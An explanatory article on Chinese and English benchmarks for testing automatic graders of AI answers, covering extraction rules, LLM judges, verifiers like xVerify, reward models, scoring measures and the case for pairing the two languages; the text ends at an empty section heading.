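# Chinese and English benchmarks for testing the graders of AI answers

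## How AI answers are graded, and what a bilingual benchmark tests

Developers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on thousands of questions at a time. People cannot mark that many answers by hand, so developers use programs called automatic graders. Some graders are a few lines of matching code, and others are language models themselves. Any grader can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. To find out how often this happens, researchers run the grader on a benchmark, which is a collection of answers that people have already marked. Many of these benchmarks include both Chinese and English material and have a single score for the two together.

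Grading mistakes can change the order of a leaderboard when two models have similar scores, as Yin argues in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026). They can also let a dangerous answer pass a safety test or produce incorrect rewards when the next model is trained.

### From question to verdict

*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese. One sample item in its drafting instructions is 中国是哪一年正式成为世界贸易组织成员? ("In which year did China formally become a member of the World Trade Organization?"). The reference answer, stored with the question as correct, is "2001".

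Suppose a model under test gets the question in both languages. In Chinese it replies 经过十五年谈判,中国在2001年12月11日加入世贸组织 ("After fifteen years of talks, China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001"). In English it replies "Talks began in 1986, and China joined on 11 December 2001." Both responses are right, so a grader should mark both correct.

The oldest method is an extraction rule. A short pattern pulls a candidate answer out of the response, and the program compares it with the reference character by character. A rule that takes the first four-digit number extracts 2001 from the Chinese response and marks the response correct. It extracts 1986 from the English response and marks a correct answer wrong. A rule that takes whatever follows the words "The answer is" extracts nothing from either. If the model had written the year in Chinese numerals, 二〇〇一年, a search for digits would have missed it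 too. A programmer can patch each of these cases, but the next dataset brings others. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, list pairs such as "one hundred" and "100" that defeat simple matching. They also describe a newer problem with models that reason at length before answering, whose responses are full of intermediate results and revised conclusions. Only three of the rule-based tools they tested could handle short-answer questions, and these agreed with the human marks on between 45% and 72% of them.

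A judge is a language model that grades under written instructions. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the practice outside English, defines a judge broadly as a model that receives the material to assess, with or without a reference answer, and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written assessment. For the WTO question, the prompt would contain the question, the response, the reference answer "2001" and an instruction to return "Correct" or "Incorrect". A competent judge recognizes that 11 December 2001 falls in 2001 and that 1986 is background. But a judge can also misread the material, and a small change in the instructions may change the verdict.

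Judges work in two formats. In pointwise grading, the judge marks a single response on its own, either with a yes or no or on a scale. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used both yes-or-no marks and a scale from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one.

A verifier has a narrower job. It takes a question, a response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response matches the reference. Developers usually make one by training a fairly small language model on many marked examples, as with xVerify. Another, from *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), can give three verdicts: correct, incorrect and invalid. It should mark both WTO responses correct. If the English one had broken off after "Talks began in 1986, and", it should be marked invalid, since it contains no answer. The verdict depends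 on the reference, so He and colleagues removed questions with more than one right answer, such as the year in which the emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne, since he did so in both 1435 and 1457.

A reward model scores a response without a reference answer. Its developers train it on human preferences between responses. It might give 4.2 to the response with 2001 and 1.7 to one with 2000, which puts them in the right order, but a score of 4.2 doesn't mean the response is true. Different reward models also use different scales. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which compares graders across languages, reports the judges' marks on their common scale of 1 to 5, but converts each reward model's scores to distances from that model's average before comparing them.

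Tests often use these methods in sequence. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of questions about images dense with information, credits every exact match by rule and sends only the remaining responses to a judge. With M exact matches, C further responses that the judge accepts, and N responses in all, a model's accuracy is 100 × (M + C) / N. For every model tested, most responses did not match exactly, so the judge graded most of them. Four tested models ranked in the same order whether the judge was GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 or the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. This supports the ranking but doesn't show which judge marks most accurately, which can only be determined by comparison with human marks.

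### What a benchmark for graders stores

Each record in such a benchmark contains a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a human verdict. In one record from the dataset of Chen and colleagues, the question is when the Indian pharmacologist Fayaz A. Malik received a young scientist's award. The reference answer is 2009, the model's response is 2001, and the human verdict is "Incorrect". The grader being tested receives the first three parts and produces its own verdict, which a program then compares with the human one. The grader can do well without knowing about Indian science, because the benchmark tests how well it marks a response against a reference answer.

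Human verdicts also need some care. For *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, two annotators labeled every record and an independent reviewer checked their work. Annotators follow written criteria, which differ between projects. He and colleagues count a response as correct if it fully includes the reference answer and does not contradict it, so "11 December 2001" passes against "2001". They mark a response "not attempted" if it neither gives the answer nor contradicts it. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to require strict string matching for names, places and dates, and to accept agreement in meaning only where the answer was a sentence. An annotator who took that literally might hesitate to accept "11 December 2001" for "2001". A grader can therefore be marked wrong on one benchmark for a verdict that another would mark correct.

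The choice of responses matters just as much. Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three general-purpose models of different sizes gave the same verdict. A stronger model then judged the rest, and people marked the cases that were still in dispute. The test set comes mainly from these cases. Accuracy on such a set should be lower than accuracy on everyday answers, and the two figures are not comparable.

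### Four places where language enters

The question, the response, the reference answer and the instructions to the grader can each be in a different language, so "grading in Chinese" can describe several different setups. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used six languages and independently varied the language of the question, the response, and the instruction that asks a model whether its own answer is right. On two of their three datasets, they used a separate judge to decide which answers were actually right. The judge's prompt includes the reference answer both in the language requested for the response and in English.

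Models don't always respond in the language the prompt asks for. When reviewers checked a sample of the responses that Yeom and colleagues had collected from fairly small models, only 61.4% were in the requested language. A table row labeled "Chinese responses" may therefore contain a fair amount of English.

The WTO question is unusually easy to grade because its reference answer is four digits, the same in both languages. Names are harder to grade. The drafting instructions for *Chinese SimpleQA* require an English personal name to appear in Chinese with the original in brackets, as in 雅各布·福格(Jakob Fugger), so a grader can match a response in either script. Many datasets give graders less to match against. Yeom and colleagues prepared a six-language version of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in which the main answers exist in every language but the accepted alternative names exist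 only in English.

The language of the instructions also varies between studies. Chen and colleagues use a single English prompt for everything their verifier marks. Fu and Liu also write their prompt in English, but fill in the name of the language under evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that they needed specially written Chinese prompts to get reliable verdicts on *Chinese SimpleQA*. So if a grader does worse on "Chinese" than on "English", any of the four may be responsible, and we can't identify which from an experiment that switches them all at once.

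### Kinds of bilingual data

Bilingual datasets also differ in how their Chinese and English items relate to each other. The examples below build on the WTO question where possible.

| Kind of data | Small example |
|---|---|
| Parallel items | The WTO question in Chinese and in English, with the same response and reference in each version |
| Native items | The WTO question as first written in Chinese; the question about Malik's award as first written in English |
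| Translated items | "Who wrote *Dracula*?" turned into 《德古拉》的作者是谁? |
| Bilingual pool | The WTO question in Chinese next to an unrelated English arithmetic problem, neither with a counterpart in the other language |
| Language-switched text | 中国是哪一年正式加入 WTO 的? Please give only the year. |

Parallel items give the cleanest comparison. If a grader passes the Chinese version of an item and fails the English one, the difference is due to language, provided the two versions are equivalent. Usually at least one version is a translation, and translations can introduce errors. Yeom and colleagues audited 144 question versions from MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into other languages, and found major defects in 38, including fractions that had turned into dates. In a benchmark for graders, the translation must also keep the wrong answers wrong. Yin used a language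 model to translate pairs of responses into Chinese and instructed it to preserve every error. If the model had fixed the weaker response, the human verdict on the pair would no longer have been correct.

Questions written separately in each language need no translation, but the results are harder to compare. *Chinese SimpleQA*, for example, has a section on Chinese culture and shares no questions with SimpleQA, its English forerunner. A grader's accuracy on the two sets may differ because of the language, the subject matter or the kinds of mistakes that models make on each.

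The same goes for a bilingual pool, which is the most common arrangement and the easiest to build, since a developer can fill one from existing datasets. Chen and colleagues used 24 datasets, of which fourteen were in English, seven were in Chinese, two had items in both languages and one was multilingual. A single accuracy figure for such a collection is a pooled score across languages.

Language-switched text mixes Chinese and English within one item. Chinese speakers often write this way about technical subjects, keeping product names and specialist terms in English. Yin's language-switched versions of English test items follow this habit.

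### The measures

Suppose a benchmark holds 100 responses, of which people marked 60 correct and 40 incorrect. A grader accepts 58 of them, 54 correct and 4 incorrect. It therefore wrongly rejects 6 and rightly rejects 36.

Accuracy is the share of the grader's verdicts that agree with the human verdicts, (54 + 36) / 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that were correct, 54 / 58, or 93%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepted, 54 / 60, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 92%.

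F1 does not count the 36 correct rejections, so it can differ from accuracy. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Math-Verify, a tool for comparing formulas, had 29.7% accuracy but an F1 of zero on classification questions. It accepted none of the correct responses, so all of its accuracy came from rejecting wrong ones.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a grader, choosing between two responses, prefers the one that people labeled better. For a reward model, that means giving the better response the higher number. Strict scoring gives no credit for a tie, while another method gives half a point. With 80 right choices, 15 wrong ones and 5 ties in 100 pairs, strict scoring gives 80% and the half-point method gives 82.5%. Yin reports both kinds of score.

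The flip rate is the share of parallel items on which a grader's verdict changes with the language. It measures the grader's consistency, and a grader can have a high flip rate yet be equally accurate in both languages. Suppose it judges 90 of 100 items correctly in English. In Chinese, it gets 8 of those 90 wrong but correctly judges 8 of the 10 it missed in English. Its accuracy is 90% in both languages, but its flip rate is 16%.

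Raw agreement flatters a grader, because two markers who guessed would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example of 100 responses, the human markers accept 60% and the grader accepts 58%. If they each accepted responses at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.60 × 0.58 of the time and both reject 0.40 × 0.42 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.516. Their actual agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or about 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

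Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be well below the raw agreement rate. The judge that Yeom and colleagues used agreed with human reviewers on 80.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.60. For *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on understanding long documents, the best candidate judge agreed with people on 97.3% of 150 items, with a kappa of 0.946. Chance agreement was about one half in both cases. It is much higher when nearly all the labels are the same, and kappa can then be low even if accuracy is excellent.

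This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two markers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two. Fu and Liu use it in an unusual way, treating one judge's verdicts in each language as the work of a separate marker. The result measures only consistency, so a judge that made the same mistakes in every language would score a perfect 1. For this reason, Fu and Liu also report accuracy.

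## The case for pairing Chinese with English datasets

Researchers who add a second language to a benchmark usually explain why when they describe how they built it. Only two of the datasets below, CheemsBench and LFQA-E, test graders; most test models that answer questions. A good reason to test those models in Chinese may be a weaker reason to test graders in Chinese, because many graders are given the correct answer.

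### Fairness to models trained on English

*LOGICGAME* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a set of puzzles that need no outside knowledge. A model receives the rules of a small game and a starting position, and must return an answer and the steps that led to it. The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, wrote the puzzles in Chinese, then translated them and their instructions into English because they worried that models trained mainly on English could be at a disadvantage. Each puzzle therefore has a matching version in the other language. A program compares the answer and the steps with reference versions, character by character, and the main score gives credit only when both match.

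The scores did not support the worry. Ten of the 14 models did better in Chinese, including Meta's Llama-3-70B, an American model, which scored 12.5% in Chinese and 4.6% in English. The percentages imply 304 puzzles per language, so Llama solved 38 in Chinese and 14 in English. Qwen2-72B, a Chinese model, dropped even more, from 20.4% in Chinese to 8.9% in English. Since models from both countries scored lower in English, the cause may be the translation, or English steps that match the reference less closely, rather than what the models learned. Gui and colleagues needed the English version to check their worry.

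### Knowledge that translation does not supply

Some benchmark builders thought translating an English test was not enough, though fairness is an argument for doing so. Huang, Bai and colleagues argued in *C-EVAL* (2023) that even a flawless translation would be inadequate, because English benchmarks lean towards knowledge of the places that produced them and a model meant for Chinese users should know Chinese history, culture and law. C-Eval includes questions from the qualifying exams for Chinese tour guides, lawyers and civil servants. *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered a similar range, from natural science to the humanities. Another team, He and colleagues, built *Chinese SimpleQA* because its forerunner tested factual knowledge only in English.

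| Dataset | Questions | Source | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 13,948 in 52 subjects | Mostly mock exams, from middle school to professional level | A rule extracts the chosen letter |
| CMMLU | 11,528 | Chinese exams | Share of correct choices |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 3,000 | Drafted by a model from texts such as Wikipedia, then checked by people | A judge compares the response with the reference answer |

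All three datasets are only in Chinese. A developer pairs them with English datasets by using both, for instance to train a verifier.

Huang et al. preferred mock exams to national exams because the national questions are widely available online and may be in a model's training data. He et al. started with 10,000 drafted questions, removed those that four strong models could all answer, and removed more with further automatic checks. Two annotators then independently looked up the answer to each remaining question, and a third settled their disagreements. About 30% of the drafted questions remained.

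The results on *Chinese SimpleQA* are the best support for the knowledge argument. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall F-score, at 67.9, just ahead of the Chinese model Doubao-pro-32k at 65.3. On the questions about Chinese culture, however, Doubao led by 61.8 to 45.7. A translated English test would probably have missed that reversal. But only 323 of the 3,000 questions concern Chinese culture. About a third of C-Eval's questions are in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and a question about the pH of a mixture has the same answer in any country. The three best models in the original C-Eval tests were GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude, none of them built specially for Chinese. GPT-4 led with 66.4%, but the score tracker in LLM Reference's *C-Eval* now lists a best result of 92.8.

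Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared native and translated questions more directly in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They ranked 30 models by their scores on each of several benchmarks, then measured how well each ranking correlated with the one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a native benchmark. For MMLU, an English exam benchmark, it was 0.47 with machine translation and 0.49 with human translation.

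Wu and colleagues conclude that translation is insufficient, and their results for exam knowledge support this, although 30 models give only a loose estimate. But ARC, a Google-translated set of science questions, reached 0.82 in Chinese, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 0.86, both higher than the native CMMLU. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language and suffers less from poor translation. If so, the need for native questions varies with the subject.

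Native exam questions also leave much of the language itself untested. Zhong and Li (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Language Quality of Chinese Large Language Models*, point out that a model can do well on multiple-choice exams and still write poor Chinese. It may put colloquial particles into an official notice or translate the same technical term differently from page to page. They find that common test sets cover too little of idioms, punctuation, formal style and mixed Chinese-English terminology.

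The knowledge argument applies less broadly to graders, because a grader with a reference answer doesn't need to know the subject. Grading C-Eval hardly requires Chinese either, since a rule only has to find the letter A, B, C or D. The judge for *Chinese SimpleQA* must at least recognize names and dates in running Chinese text. Local knowledge should matter most for a reward model, which has no reference answer.

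### What translation lost in fact-checking

A developer could also avoid Chinese tools by translating Chinese text into English and using an English system. *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?* (Zhang, Guo and Vlachos, 2024) tests this approach on CHEF, a set of real Chinese claims with hand-annotated evidence. A fact-checking model decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. This task resembles a verifier's, with evidence in place of a reference answer.

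The table gives accuracy on CHEF both with evidence the team's own search program retrieved and with human-annotated evidence. DeBERTa is a fairly small language model with English, Chinese and multilingual versions.

| Method | Retrieved evidence | Human-annotated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 translates into English, English DeBERTa decides | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Multilingual DeBERTa, trained on English translations, tested on Chinese | 56.8% | 60.3% |
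| Multilingual DeBERTa, trained on the Chinese data | 71.9% | 79.9% |
| Chinese DeBERTa, trained on the Chinese data | 74.5% | 81.5% |

Translating the Chinese text into English led to scores about 12 points lower than the Chinese model's. Some of the loss came from mistranslated phrases. In one claim, 提干, which means that two schoolchildren "were promoted", was translated as "raised eyebrows", and ChatGPT marked the claim as refuted although CHEF labels it supported. After training on Chinese data, the multilingual model scored within three points of the Chinese model, so the training data mattered more than having a model for Chinese alone.

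Part of the gain could have come from shortcuts. In CHEF, 66% of the health claims are refuted and 72% of the culture claims are supported, so a model can score fairly well by looking at the topic. To remove this advantage, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 750 new claim-and-evidence pairs that kept most of the original words but reversed the label. The Chinese model fell to 57.8% on these and the translation route to 43.7%. Both had relied on shortcuts, but the Chinese model still led by 14 points.

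Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments in early 2024. Current models are better at translating and at reading Chinese, so the size of the loss reflects the models of that time. But a mistranslated phrase can still lead any grader that works from a translation to a confident wrong verdict.

### Preferences collected in Chinese

Most public preference data for training reward models is in English. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CheemsBench, a test of reward models based entirely on human judgments of Chinese responses. It has 2,492 prompts, 1,146 from open datasets and 1,346 from real users. Each prompt has five responses from various models.

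Ranking five long responses at once is hard, so annotators compared three at a time. Every prompt went through five such comparisons, each by a different person. Their preferences could form a circle, with one annotator preferring A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. A program merges the responses in each circle into a tied group until no circles remain. The result is a ranking with ties, which the program splits into pairs for scoring.

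The leading reward models did much worse on CheemsBench, a Chinese benchmark, than on RewardBench, the usual English test. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human preference on 93.8% of the pairs in RewardBench, but on CheemsBench it matched only 75.4% for open prompts and 74.8% for user instructions. It ordered every pair correctly for less than a third of the CheemsBench prompts.

This drop of almost 20 points may not be due entirely to the switch to Chinese, because the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, responses and annotation. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that some of the drop has little to do with language. They had 26 reward models each pick the best of 32 responses to a prompt. CheemsBench predicted the quality of the picks better than RewardBench did, even when the task was in English. It therefore seems to be a more demanding test of reward models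 in general.

Training on Chinese preferences helped. Wen and colleagues built a reward model from a large Chinese dataset, partly labeled by people and partly by GPT-4o, and it reached 85.7% and 83.2% on the two parts of CheemsBench. Because people labeled the benchmark and their share of the training data under the same procedure, the model may have learned these annotators' habits as well as something about Chinese readers. Existing Chinese data was much less useful. When the team trained the same base model on each public dataset separately, the best Chinese one, Huozi, gave 72.8% on the open prompts, while the best English one, UltraFeedback, gave 76.8% even though the prompts were in Chinese.

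### Why Chinese is so often the second language

Speakers of Hindi or Spanish could make every argument above for their own language. To see which languages benchmarks cover, Wu and colleagues reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented benchmarks in languages other than English. Although they excluded English-only benchmarks, English still appeared most often, close to 1,000 times, because so many multilingual datasets include it. Chinese came second. Of the benchmarks, 61.4% involved no translation and another 13.2% used human translators. News and social media supplied 30% of the content, while health and law together supplied about 8%.

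China's share of this work rose from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024. Among the five leading countries, which also include India, Germany, Britain and the United States, only China's share grew steadily.

Zhang and colleagues chose Chinese because it was the only language besides English for which they knew of a hand-annotated set of real claims and evidence, and because several of them were native speakers. Chinese exam papers are also attractive because teachers have already written the questions and reference answers, often with a marking scheme, and because the subjects include law and medicine, which are scarce elsewhere.

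Commercial interests may explain the pairing, though this is an inference, since no builder gives them as a reason. Many of these datasets come from Chinese universities and companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu AI and the social media company Xiaohongshu. These teams can easily find annotators who read Chinese. Their products have to work for Chinese users, and they need English scores to compare their models with American ones. If the inference is right, the builders chose the two languages because of where they work and sell, not because the pair tests graders especially well.

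### Paired but seldom parallel

The main objection to these pairings is that the Chinese and English datasets usually contain different questions. LogicGame, LongBench Pro and LFQA-E all come in both languages, but only LogicGame has the same questions in each.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was designed for both languages from the start. It tests how well models handle long documents and has 1,500 items, five for every combination of 25 tasks, two languages and six document lengths. Five strong models drafted questions and reference answers for real documents from the internet, and people selected and corrected the drafts. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3% had fully correct answers. Programs mark the responses, mostly by matching them against the reference answers. The Chinese and English halves therefore have the same number of items, the same tasks and the same document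 lengths, but they use different documents.

Llama-3.1-405B scored higher in English (44.5) than in Chinese (36.9), while the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored higher in Chinese (59.9) than in English (56.5) on the same items. Llama's gap alone might only mean that the Chinese documents were harder, but that can't explain both results, so at least one of the models must really be stronger in one language. GPT-5 led in English, by less than one point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led in Chinese.

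The Chinese and English halves of *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) have much less in common. The benchmark tests how well graders choose between two paragraph-length answers, given a reference answer and the option of declaring a tie. The 592 Chinese questions come from practice papers for the college entrance exam and from postgraduate entrance exams, and students wrote some of the answers. The 1,026 English questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The halves share no subjects. The Chinese half covers six, such as law and history, and the English half covers nine, such as physics and engineering.

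GPT-4o agreed with the expert verdicts on 61.7% of the English comparisons and 53.2% of the Chinese ones. Three annotators with doctorates, whom Fan and colleagues hired as a human baseline, also did worse in Chinese, scoring 76.5% compared with 83.3% in English. If harder material caused their drop of nearly seven points, it may also have caused most of GPT-4o's 8.5-point drop, which would otherwise suggest a weakness in Chinese. Few bilingual benchmarks report the human scores that make this comparison possible. Combining both halves into a single score also causes statistical problems when the items differ this much.

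Translating one half into the other language would make the items parallel, but it would create the problem that Huang and colleagues described, because the questions would still be about the country where they were written. An American history test translated into Chinese has this problem, as does a Chinese civil service exam translated into English. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose between items they can compare exactly and items that suit the people who use each language.

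One way to handle this is to keep the Chinese and English results separate. The University of Hong Kong's business school, which ranks models, tests them separately in what it calls Chinese and English contexts. According to its *General Language Capability Evaluation Datasets*, the school-level questions in Chinese come mainly from the entrance exams of Chinese provinces and cities, and those in English from US state exams. The university-level questions are less separate, because some of the Chinese ones are translated from English.

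Researchers at Cohere and Google also favor separate scores for each language, according to Slator's trade report *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. They advise test builders to write prompts in the target language where possible and to document any translation. They also warn that many multilingual tests have fewer than 500 prompts per language, too few to trust small differences. LogicGame has 304 puzzles in each language, so a three-point gap between two models is a difference of about nine puzzles.

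## One grader for a mixed pool of Chinese and English answers

A team can mark Chinese and English answers with the same grader and still report the scores separately. Several developers of verifiers train a single small model on a pool of marked answers in both languages. Because a verifier is given the reference answer, it doesn't need subject knowledge. It only has to find the final answer in a response and decide whether it matches the reference. If that skill is nearly the same in Chinese and English, a model can learn it once from examples in both. A developer can then run one small model on every dataset instead of maintaining rules and prompts for each.

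### xFinder and the trouble with rules

The work began with English. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examined three popular evaluation frameworks, software packages that question a model, extract its answers with rules and compute a score. They tested Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and changed only the extraction rules. The model scored 80.3% with LM Eval Harness's rules, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 2.2% with UltraEval's.

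An extraction rule can fail on unforeseen wording, and it has nothing to extract when a response never answers the question. It can also reach the right verdict by luck. In one case the reference answer was C, and the tested model wrote that A was not the answer and chose D. OpenCompass extracted A and marked the response wrong. The verdict was correct, but the extracted answer should have been D. Yu and colleagues therefore measured extraction accuracy, the share of responses from which a tool extracts the same answer as a person would, separately from the accuracy of the verdicts.

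The Key Answer Finder dataset, built to train a replacement for the rules, draws on 19 existing datasets, all in English. It covers multiple-choice questions, short texts, category labels and mathematics. The 26,900 training responses and 4,961 test responses come from eight of the datasets. Another 4,482 responses, the generalization set, come from the remaining eleven and test the tool on unfamiliar questions. GPT-4 labeled the training responses twice, and people relabeled the mathematics responses and any others on which the two labels differed. People labeled all of the test and generalization sets.

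On the generalization set, OpenCompass had the best rules, which extracted the right answer 74.4% of the time but could handle only multiple-choice questions and mathematics. GPT-4 managed 69.6%. The smallest version of xFinder, with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 93.4%, and a version with 8 billion reached 95.2%. The verdicts based on these extractions were right about 97.5% of the time for both xFinder versions, compared with 88.7% for OpenCompass and 88.4% for GPT-4 with its better prompt.

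So a trained model could replace extraction rules, at least in English. But xFinder still used a simple matching rule for the last step, comparing the extracted answer with the reference.

### How xVerify was built

Chen and colleagues, including several of xFinder's developers, trained xVerify to make the comparison as well, and added Chinese. To test xVerify's multilingual ability, they chose 24 datasets so that each of four question types included both Chinese and English.

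| Question type | Chinese | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | C-Eval, CMMLU | GPQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux | |
| Mathematics | CMATH | AIME 2024, AMC23, GSM8K, MATH | LiveMathBench, OlympiadBench, MGSM |
| Short answer | CHID, Chinese SimpleQA | ARC, DROP, FRAMES, SimpleQA | |
| Classification | CLUEWSC, CMNLI | AgNews, Amazon | |

Nineteen models, twelve of them from Chinese developers, answered questions from these datasets under eight kinds of prompt. Some prompts included five worked examples, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some required the response to end with "The answer is". The resulting 191,600 responses varied widely in form, and a few were more than 6,000 characters long.

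Chen and colleagues selected responses from these for their dataset, VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning). Its training and test sets use 17 of the datasets and 15 of the models. Its generalization set uses the other seven datasets and all 19 models, so it includes questions and some models that were absent from xVerify's training data.

GPT-4o marked every selected response twice, under two prompts. In the training set, people then marked only the responses to harder mathematics questions and those on which GPT-4o's two marks differed. They marked every response in the test and generalization sets. Most of the training labels therefore come from GPT-4o, and xVerify partly learns to reproduce GPT-4o's marking, but its scores measure how well it agrees with human marks.

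The eight annotators had instructions for cases that careful markers might disagree on. If a response names option B but quotes the text of option C, it counts as answering C. A long response that keeps changing its answer without settling on one is incorrect. A response that is unrelated to the question but happens to contain the right answer is also incorrect.

The team then enlarged all three sets by rewriting some of the items, which increased the training set from 36,941 responses to 43,204. In multiple-choice questions, they replaced the option letters with Arabic or Roman numerals and added or removed wrong options. For mathematics, they had GPT-4o supply equivalent forms of an answer, such as 2.7 × 10³ for 2,700. They also used more than 1,000 patterns to vary the closing sentence, for example changing "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". The sample answers they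 showed GPT-4o include "Two thousand seven hundred" but no Chinese numeral such as 二千七百, so this step may have prepared xVerify better for variation in English than in Chinese.

Chen and colleagues define the verifier's task as extraction followed by an equivalence check. For a question q, a response r and a reference answer a, the verdict is

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here ε collects the candidate answers in the response, scores how well each fits the question and keeps the best. For the English response about the WTO, the candidates are 1986 and 11 December 2001, and ε should keep the second. Then ψ compares it with the reference, "2001", and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The definition of ψ combines three checks. One simplifies mathematical expressions and converts their units, one measures whether two texts are close enough in meaning, and one treats different ways of writing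 a symbol, such as "alpha" and α, as the same.

The trained model doesn't run these steps as separate code, and it outputs only "Correct" or "Incorrect". If it wrongly rejects a Chinese response, the output doesn't show whether the model extracted the wrong answer or failed to recognize that 雅各布·福格 and Jakob Fugger are the same person.

### Results on VAR

Chen and colleagues trained 14 versions of xVerify, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from base models in five families. The table compares the accuracy of three of them with that of other graders.

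| Grader | Test set | Generalization set |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| xVerify, 7 billion | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| xVerify, 14 billion (built on Qwen2.5) | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| CompassJudger-1, 32 billion | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| CompassJudger-1, 14 billion | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 68.1% | 71.4% |
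| OpenCompass rules (multiple choice and mathematics only) | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Math-Verify rules | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| LM Eval Harness rules | 48.3% | 51.3% |

The best xVerify score on the test set is only about half a point above GPT-4o's, a difference of 34 responses out of 6,122. The smallest version matters more in practice because it nearly matches GPT-4o and takes little compute to run. It marked 200 responses in about 40 seconds on average, while the 13-billion-parameter Auto-J took 47 minutes.

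Some judges' low scores need a caveat, because their developers had not mainly designed them to mark answers right or wrong. Auto-J writes a critique and then gives a rating from 1 to 10, which someone has to convert into right or wrong. CompassJudger's official prompt is for pairwise grading, so Chen and colleagues gave it xVerify's prompt instead.

None of these figures measures how well xVerify grades Chinese answers. Chen and colleagues break the results down by question type, not by language, in both the main tables and the appendix tables for all 14 versions. Question type can't serve as a proxy for language either. For example, the short answers in the generalization set come only from ARC and SimpleQA, which are both in English, even though Chinese items make up about two fifths of the training set.

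Much of the marking also depends less on language than one might expect in a bilingual test set. Multiple-choice questions and mathematics make up 65% of the set, and their final answers are mostly letters, numbers and formulas. Yeom and colleagues told their reviewers to record the language of such a response as "indeterminate", since "B" or "42" is neither Chinese nor English. A verifier still has to find the "B" in a page of Chinese reasoning, but it doesn't have to compare two pieces of Chinese text. This makes it plausible that one verifier can mark exam questions and mathematics in both languages, though answers that are names or whole sentences are a harder test.

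One of Chen and colleagues' experiments does give separate Chinese results, but they measure a model trained with xVerify, not xVerify's own accuracy. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on English questions and rewarded it when a grader accepted its answers. Its average over seven test sets rose from 54.6% to 73.0% with xVerify as the grader and to 72.2% with Math-Verify. Two of those sets, CMMLU and the idiom test CHID, are in Chinese and have 250 questions each. The model trained with xVerify got one more question right on CMMLU than the model trained with Math-Verify, and one fewer on CHID. When the team repeated the experiment with Llama3.1-8B, the model trained with xVerify got four more right on CMMLU and six more on CHID. These differences are too small to show which grader helps more with Chinese, and neither grader marked answers to Chinese questions during training.

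### The bilingual Auto-J

Auto-J also comes in a bilingual version with 6 billion parameters. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it did slightly better than the 13-billion-parameter version. Its Chinese training might explain the difference.

But a smaller judge can score higher for other reasons. JudgeLM, another family of judges in the same comparison, scored 65.8% on the test set with 13 billion parameters and 51.8% with 33 billion. Models of different sizes also have different base models, so the two Auto-J versions differ in more than their training languages.

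Another possible cause is how generously each version rates answers. On mathematics in the generalization set, the larger Auto-J had 76.5% accuracy but an F1 of 9.9%. Combined with GPT-4o's figures for the same responses, these scores imply that it accepted fewer than one in ten of the correct responses, and that most of its accuracy came from rejecting wrong ones. A version that gave slightly more generous ratings could score higher without understanding either language better.

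Because the scores pool both languages, the bilingual version's lead could have come from the English items. To isolate the effect of language, a team would have to train the same base model twice, once with Chinese examples and once with the same number of additional English ones, and report the scores for each language separately.

### A test made of disputed answers

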